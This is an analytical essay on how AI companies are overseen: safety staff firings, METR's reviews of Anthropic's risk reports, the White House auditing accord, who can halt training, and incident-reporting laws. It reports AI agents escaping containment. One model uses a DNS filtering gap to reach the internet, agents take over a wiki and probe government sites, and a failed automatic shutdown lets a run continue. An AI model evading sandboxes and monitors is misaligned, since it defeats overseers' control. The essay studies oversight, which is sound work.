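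OpenAI replied that all three fired safety team members had repeatedly broken clear rules on sensitive information, in ways that went beyond their work with outside evaluators. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," a research leader wrote to staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details.

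Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that holds dangerous secrets must be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, and it may have good reasons not to discuss a case publicly. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, argues that if last month's normal conduct is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". The letter asks the company to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI could also give written reasons when it dismisses safety staff, and let the Safety and Security Committee review each case. That would protect honest employees, and OpenAI too if its account is true.

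When internal routes fail, employees can go to the press or resign. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* describes a researcher who left because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users. OpenAI had also dismissed a safety executive who opposed its plans for erotica. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew attention from lawmakers. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that someone is sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right. The company also loses a person who was willing to object.

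Employees are safer when they object in large numbers. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, signed a letter calling for slower development. Some employees also disagree openly without leaving. Evan Hubinger has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and he stayed at Anthropic, where the directors can ask him about his reasoning.

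## Outside evaluators and auditors

Outsiders can criticise a company more freely than employees, who may lose their jobs for objecting to a launch, or internal auditors, who report to a board that the founders may control. This is true only if the company shows outsiders enough information and doesn't decide what they may publish. The words "evaluator" and "auditor" cover several different jobs, and a company can pass one kind of check while failing another.

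### Three jobs for an outsider

Outsiders can test a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. They can also review whether the evidence in a company's risk argument supports its conclusion, and audit whether staff use the safeguards the company describes.

| | Testing a model | Reviewing a risk argument | Auditing controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | A version that does not refuse dangerous requests, good tools, plenty of time and the model's written reasoning | The unredacted report, the data behind it and the staff who wrote it | Logs, incident records, interviews, and the right to choose which cases to inspect |
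| **What a clean result shows** | The model did nothing alarming in these tests | The conclusion follows from the evidence | The controls worked in the cases inspected |
| **What it does not show** | How the model acts when it does not suspect a test, or after more training | That the evidence is true and complete | That the controls are strong enough |

The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the difference. Testers would have confirmed that OpenAI's unreleased models were very good at hacking, which the company already knew. A reviewer reading an argument that the tests were safe might have asked why OpenAI trusted its sandbox, but would have had to take the company's word that its monitors were watching the agents. An auditor who compared that claim with the logs could have found that the best monitors were not running.

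Audits can also miss problems. If an auditor picks 60 of a company's 3,000 internal tests at random and finds monitoring switched on in all of them, up to about 5 per cent of the tests, or 150, could still have run without it, and a single unmonitored test could be enough for an agent to escape. The auditor might also confirm that every sandbox matched the company's design but miss a flaw in the design itself.

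Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a company's safety argument without running new tests. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at answering such surveys accurately.

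On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since suggested that the model could not do such work, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. The public has no such experience with a model that a company uses only internally.

### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), produced in August, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model that pursued the wrong goals could do enormous damage. Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims, including that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little expected harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed a severe misalignment affecting everything a model does. It also claims that safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophes that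 misalignment might otherwise cause. The report contains Claude's review of this assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is not fully independent.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered on METR's behalf whether the risk was as low as Anthropic claimed. They worked only from the private version of the report, which contains material Anthropic left out of the public one. They did not test the models or inspect Anthropic's logs for the review, which they describe as "relatively lightweight".

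Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk in July 2026 was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because they trusted the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reason is uncomfortable because Anthropic is working hard to make its models more capable.

The reviewers seriously doubted Anthropic's methods, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

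Saying that METR agreed with Anthropic is true but misleading, because a director who heard only that would miss the warning that the same methods might not work for the next model.

### Working inside the company

In September, Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Besides testing finished models, they would examine how Anthropic trains them, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. METR's October reviewers did not have this access because Anthropic had engaged them under earlier terms.

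The new arrangement began in mid-October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats. Anthropic was also in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

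METR published its first results under the arrangement on 5 November, and they show what extra access can reveal. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a great deal, but put the gain at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

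The public statement made the speed-up sound smaller and more certain than Anthropic privately believed, though it was not false. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

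Anthropic still controlled much of what the public could read. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions but can remove confidential information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

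Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable safety reason but also a commercial one, and readers can't tell which was decisive for any particular redaction. A government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could read the full text and state whether the cuts were justified. Heavy redaction is also avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where METR noted it.

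Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. But those supervisors have a legal right to be there and can order changes, whereas Anthropic could ask METR to leave. Even government supervisors can grow too close to the banks they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Columbia University professor David Beim reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this danger, but some of their knowledge of each company would be lost.

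### Six signatures and no penalties

On 29 September, six companies made a broader but less specific promise at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Many people call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

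The two-page document sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
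3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

These layers closely resemble the three lines model, with an outside auditor and a board committee added. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is somewhat ambiguous. A company could hire an outsider who only tests models and therefore could not establish whether the company's internal controls work.

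The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now, the agreement creates no new legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A signatory that never hired an auditor would be embarrassed and might anger the president, but it would not be fined. If it falsely told customers or investors that it had hired one, however, ordinary laws against deception would apply. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a path to self-regulation but thinks that it leaves important questions open.

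The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the schedule. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. By the same date, it should also "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

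No date is set for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline before any auditing had been done. Auditors also need a standard to compare a company's conduct with, but the companies will hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. Early hiring could be useful if the auditors told a company that its draft standards were too vague to check. But the standards are internal, so the company can ignore that advice.

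### What happened to the promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, for example, to let people inside and outside the company test their models for dangers before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to publish reports on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined later.

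In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and used it to score all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

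Companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights, since the researchers could count only what companies had made public, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But neither the government nor the public could tell whether these companies had kept their promise. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. An external auditor could help by confirming that a company protects its weights without publishing how. The 2026 agreement is better in that respect, if the auditors are independent and publish their findings.

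### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the commentator SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR falls well short of independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth a lot. SE Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

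These ties would trouble a financial auditor, but METR has still criticised Anthropic in public. It has also agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in all three of its reviews of the company's risk reports since May. Both an honest evaluator and a deferential one might have agreed, because the risk may really have been low. They would behave differently only if Anthropic wanted to go ahead with a model that the evidence suggested was dangerous.

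SE Gyges's objection about size is harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. If each of the six signatories wanted an embedded team as large as the one at Anthropic, METR would need 36 people for that work alone.

Large accounting and consulting firms have far more staff, but also more commercial conflicts of interest. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), partners at the accounting firm EY encourage boards to oversee AI more actively. The advice may be sound, but EY sells audits and risk consulting, so its partners have a commercial interest in companies following it. Accenture has a more direct conflict when it comes to Anthropic. In December 2025, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude and to help other businesses adopt it, so a harsh report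 on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales.

Financial auditors had the same problem before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Audit firms then inspected one another, and weeks after the bankruptcy, the rival firm Deloitte published a review that found Andersen's quality controls acceptable.

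| | Before 2002 | Under Sarbanes-Oxley | Under the Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the auditor** | Usually the managers | A committee of independent directors | The company |
| **Who pays** | The company | The company | Not specified, so probably the company |
| **What else the auditor may sell it** | Almost anything | Few kinds of consulting | No stated limit |
| **Who sets the auditing standards** | The accounting profession | A public board under the Securities and Exchange Commission | The companies, so far |
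| **Who inspects the auditors** | Other audit firms | The same public board | Nobody, so far |

Sarbanes-Oxley also requires chief executives to certify their company's accounts personally, and those who knowingly sign false ones can go to prison. In roughly four in ten of the audits that the new inspectors examined in 2024, the auditor had still approved accounts or controls without enough evidence, though the rate for all audits is presumably lower because the inspectors deliberately pick many risky ones. But under the old system of firms reviewing one another, few of these failures would have come to light. No official body inspects AI evaluators in a comparable way, so a bad evaluation might go unnoticed until a model caused harm.

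Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still pay their own auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing this can make a large difference. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) found that these auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, when 59 per cent did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a dirty plant as clean, and the plants then cut their pollution.

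The danger from an AI model is much harder to measure than soot, and there are too few qualified evaluators to assign them entirely at random. AI companies could still pay into a shared fund and let someone else assign the evaluators. The evaluators would then have less reason to please the company they were examining.

### A standard written by the companies

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still building in the autumn of 2026, might run such a fund. It could also give auditors a common standard in place of six internal ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in October, in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, that the leading companies were working on different versions of self-regulation, all voluntary.

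AI companies know better than anyone which tests are useful, so they should help write the standards. But they also benefit from standards they already meet, and large companies might even favour expensive requirements that a smaller competitor could not afford. Giving independent scientists and people from outside the industry a majority of the votes on the standards would reduce both problems.

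The companies modelled the Authority on a brokers' organisation that can fine or expel its members. Expulsion usually ends a member's business, because American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of the organisation's rules and can overturn its punishments. But a frontier AI company that disliked the Authority's standards could leave and keep training models.

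## Who can stop a training run or a release

An auditor who finds that a company's safeguards don't work still needs someone who can act on the finding. *Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, defines control as requiring identifiable people who can prevent or interrupt an action while there is still time to change the outcome. Warnings, audits and recommendations don't count as control under this definition.

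The powers to warn, advise, veto and halt are easy to confuse. Anyone can give a warning, but nobody has to respond to it. An adviser has a recognised right to be heard before a decision, though the decision-maker can reject the advice. Someone with a veto can block a decision before it takes effect, and someone with the authority to halt can stop something already running. At OpenAI, two employees warned executives by email about poor monitoring. The Safety Advisory Group advises, the Safety and Security Committee can veto a release, and on-call staff can halt a test.

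A veto over releases is easier to use than the authority to halt a training run. If a release needs a committee's approval, the committee can block it by doing nothing. A training run continues until somebody intervenes, so whoever is responsible for stopping it must learn of the problem, decide quickly and have a working way to shut it down. A company could give its directors a strong veto over releases and still have nobody who can stop an agent overnight.

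### A dangerous model at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that can break into hospital networks without human help. The Safety Advisory Group, leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the test results and recommends offering the model only to vetted security firms. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations". Sam Altman, or whoever he has designated, could conclude that filters against hacking requests are good enough and approve a general release.

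OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could still stop Altman from releasing a model. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed before its restructuring, lets the committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Altman therefore could not answer the committee by showing that OpenAI had followed its own rules.

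It is less clear whether OpenAI has to wait for the committee. The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the charity and the company. If that means prior approval, OpenAI can't release the hospital model until the committee agrees. If the committee can only halt releases, OpenAI can release the model unless the committee hears about it and objects in time. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the wording of the contract or its own definition of "safety and security".

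It is also unclear whether the committee's powers cover training runs. The committee oversees safety in both the development and deployment of models, so its approval right may well extend to training, but the passage about halting mentions only releases.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that on many other occasions the committee's questions or requests for more data had ended up delaying a model. Not For Private Gain adds that he reported no pushback. That is encouraging, but it also means nobody knows what would happen if Altman refused. California could ask a San Francisco court to enforce the memorandum, but millions of people might be using the model before a judge ruled.

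The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff to help oversee the company. In the hospital example, they would depend largely on information from the executives whose decision they were checking. It is also not public whether anyone told them about the early signs of trouble before the Hugging Face break-in. When Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could apply that standard to the committee by publishing the contract and a list of the releases it has delayed.

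### The same model at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's rules used to be fairly clear about who decided. Under the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, which gave directors and trustees a chance to object but no veto. The policy had no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two officials. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is also a co-founder with a very large shareholding.

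It is unclear how much of that procedure would now apply to the hospital model. Since the current version has no formal threshold for hacking, the company's leaders would decide case by case, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview. Stokel-Walker could not find the answer in the share prospectus either. Dario Amodei would most likely make the final decision. The board could overrule him, and the trust could replace the directors it appoints, but neither would stop a launch quickly.

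Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does cover hacking. A model that crosses its hacking threshold can go on general release only after an appropriate governance body has judged its safety case adequate. The February 2025 version gave the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples. An outsider cannot tell from this whether one council's approval is enough, or whether Demis Hassabis or Alphabet's chief executive could overrule a refusal. The councils are internal, and Google has no equivalent of OpenAI's charity to appeal to.

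### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI stopped work twice in 2026. One stoppage came right after the Hugging Face break-in, when it halted its frontier models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a different model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and it slowed the model's release. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration about this voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

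OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning on 18 August, when its largest planned run was still on hold. The announcement uses "we" throughout and does not specify who ordered the pause or whether the committee took part.

OpenAI used the time to separate risky work from the internet and to monitor many more of its training runs and tests. It estimated that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Committing that much computing power is a good sign that the changes were real.

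Not For Private Gain reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical. OpenAI had expected, in its Preparedness Framework, to write safeguards for Critical models before it built one, but it had not yet updated the framework. Not For Private Gain therefore argues that OpenAI was improvising. The company at least improvised cautiously, but a restart is hard to judge when nobody has written down beforehand what would justify it.

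According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic set itself apart from OpenAI by arguing that its own safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. The argument was not very convincing, because less than three weeks earlier Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

### OpenAI's second pause

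The second pause began with a much smaller incident. On 20 September, an internal research model was training on search tasks with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to ask a public chatbot for help.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the run continued for two and a half more hours before someone stopped it manually. OpenAI's new rule gives staff 30 minutes to clear a sufficiently severe alert or pause the run. If this alert was severe enough for the rule to apply, the pause came about two hours late.

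IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it but did not stop it. A safety case that relies on monitoring also needs evidence that somebody will act on an alert.

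After stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools, but kept ChatGPT online. It announced this on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. OpenAI again did not name the person who made the decision.

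The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI abandoned the run that had escaped and planned a new one with more alignment training. It also rebuilt its training systems to work entirely offline and had its strongest models attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how these models looked for ways out of their virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate.

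In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central switch that connects to every research job that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. This design is sensible because a fault causes an unnecessary stop instead of an uncontrolled run. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

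The 35 seconds are measured from the decision to stop, not from the model's first unauthorised action. With a working switch, the person who acknowledged September's alert could have ended the run within a minute. The switch would not have helped in June, because the on-call staff who saw an alert about the hacking tests advised that stopping them "was not required".

### A name, a date, a number and a stop

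Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for a company that claims someone can say no. To pass, the company must name the person who owns the decision, not just a committee or job title. It must give the date the arrangement took effect and a number that someone else can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also identify a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

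| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named owner** | Partly. Altman or a delegate decides on releases, but nobody has put a name to the two pauses | Partly. The earlier policy gave two officials the decision, but final sign-off is now unclear | No. The framework refers to a governance body |
| **Date** | Yes. The committee's authority dates from September 2024, and California confirmed it in October 2025 | Partly. The policy has a date, but does not clearly establish who can stop a release | Partly, for the same reason |
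| **Number** | Partly. Kolter gave a figure of two formal delays, but there is no count of challenges | No published count | No published count |
| **Stop used or tested** | Yes. OpenAI has halted training twice, although an automatic shutdown failed | Partly. It has restricted a release and postponed a training run | None on the public record |

OpenAI comes closest, but no company passes. Some of OpenAI's best evidence became public under legal pressure, when California's attorney general published the memorandum and Kolter gave his figure while testifying at a trial. Anthropic might deserve more credit for its stops. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused non-essential training after its own incidents, but the newspaper gives no source.

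The table shows a drawback of the test. OpenAI gets credit for stopping partly because its models escaped, while a company with better containment might have had nothing to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this and, partly for this reason, prefer to count decisions that changed after a challenge. Three of them work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting the idea, but the test costs almost nothing to apply.

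They also found that no laboratory had described anyone outside the company who could stop it. OpenAI's committee comes closest because it belongs to the charity, not the company. But until Christiano joined, every member except Kolter was also a director of the company. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, using a power that Anthropic had never agreed to.

### One person's veto or a committee's

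A single person can decide quickly and cannot shift the blame to colleagues. Committees should make fewer mistakes, depending on how they vote. In this invented example, each reviewer recognises 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 10 per cent of safe ones.

| Who must object to block a release | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **A single reviewer** | 80% | 10% |
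| **Any one of five** | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| **At least three of five** | 94% | 1% |
| **All five** | 33% | Almost none |

A majority vote does better than a single reviewer on both counts, but only if the five members form their opinions independently. If they all read the same summary from the same executive, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the committee will be much slower than one reviewer and little better. This is a strong reason to give OpenAI's committee its own technical staff.

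Letting any one of the five block a release delays many safe models, but the delays may be worthwhile when nobody can reverse the decision. Before a rocket launch, controllers at each station say "go" or "no-go", and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Publishing a model's weights is similarly final. Offering access over the internet while keeping the weights private is easier to undo, so a majority vote is probably good enough.

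False alarms also put the person who raises them at risk. If one model in twenty is dangerous, the single reviewer in the example would correctly block four out of 100 models and wrongly block nine or ten, so about seven in ten objections would delay a safe model. A chief executive who looked only at the results might conclude that the reviewer was bad at the job, even though removing the reviewer would let through the four dangerous models that the reviewer would have blocked.

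Rosenbacke and colleagues propose decision records that would help to defend such a reviewer. They also describe the opposite danger, that people who expect blame for every bad result will choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. A reviewer who expects that kind of blame might block almost everything.

Committees are too slow to halt something already running. Someone stopped the model that escaped in September less than three hours after it got out, and few boards could arrange a call in that time. The person on duty therefore needs the authority to halt a run alone. A mistaken halt of an hour or two wastes computing time but does little lasting damage. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, which would prevent one overcautious engineer from holding up a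 company for weeks.

In Toyota's factories, any worker who sees a fault can pull the "andon cord". The line usually keeps moving briefly while a team leader tries to fix the problem, then stops if the leader can't. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is similar. Toyota also forbids managers to punish workers for pulling the cord, and without that protection few people would risk it.

Anyone with the power to stop a training run or a release needs protection from people who want it to go ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give this power to someone who does not report to the chief executive and whom the laboratory cannot dismiss. Kolter is only partly protected, because the charity's board, which overlaps heavily with the company's, could presumably choose another chair. OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require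 notice of a new chair. Delaware's broader right to notice of governance changes, listed in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), might cover a change of chair.

On-call engineers have less protection than Kolter. It is unclear whether California's whistleblower law would protect an engineer who stopped an expensive training run because of an alert that turned out to be false.

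## What companies must report to governments

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to explain how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to officials. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Companies also report some risks voluntarily, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it told the Trump administration that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking.

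### Three laws and their terms

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 brought it much closer to California's law.

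The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act covers severe risks only briefly, so independent experts led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote a safety chapter for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign, such as Meta, have to show it another way.

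| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must report** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Largely the same companies | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| **Regular reports** | A public safety framework, a public report on each new frontier model, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | A similar public framework and model reports | A safety framework and a report on each model, both for the Commission's AI Office |
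| **Serious incidents** | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **What stays secret** | Incident reports and internal-use summaries, plus trade secrets and security details in public documents | Trade secrets and security details in public documents | Most of what the AI Office receives |
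| **Largest penalty** | $1 million per violation, for companies above the revenue line | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |

A company with $40 billion in annual revenue that concealed an incident could owe a penalty of $1 million in California but $1.2 billion in Europe. In both American states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so victims cannot.

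California also lets companies decide most of what their reports contain. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for disclosures. Developers must describe whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The larger companies must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that assesses its internal models superficially will have little to summarise. These summaries are due every three months unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule.

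### One incident and its deadlines

Suppose in March 2027 an agent escapes from a company's internal test and shuts down a hospital network in Lyon for four days, and a patient dies. The agent runs on a model that the company already sells in both American states and in Europe. Training the model took enough computing power for all three laws to apply. Day 0 is the day engineers trace the attack to their own agent.

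| Day | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| **1** | California: alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if the agent still poses an imminent danger to life |
| **2** | EU: send a first report, if the disruption to the hospital was serious and irreversible |
| **3** | New York: report the incident |
| **5** | EU: send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach |
| **10** | EU: send a first report on a death |
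| **15** | California: report the incident. EU: send a first report on serious harm to health or property |
| **30** | EU: update a report sent on day 2, if the incident is still unresolved |
| **60 days after it ends** | EU: send a final report |

In practice, the company would send the AI Office one report by the earliest European deadline that applied, though lawyers could argue over which one that was. BCLP, a law firm, describes the two-day deadline as covering "serious and irreversible" disruption to critical infrastructure, and this disruption might not count as irreversible because the hospital reopened after four days. A company that waited until day 5 for that reason would risk missing the deadline for little benefit.

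The deadlines start when the company knows enough about an incident, rather than when the harm begins. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that in Europe a company needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that its model caused the harm. The European deadlines could therefore start before the company's engineers are certain. California's 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers the incident.

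Slow detection of an incident can delay a company's report to government more than a long reporting deadline does. At OpenAI, the agents first reached the internet 54 days before an alert on 19 July led staff to them. A 72-hour deadline starting on 19 July would have ended only 12 days earlier than a 15-day one.

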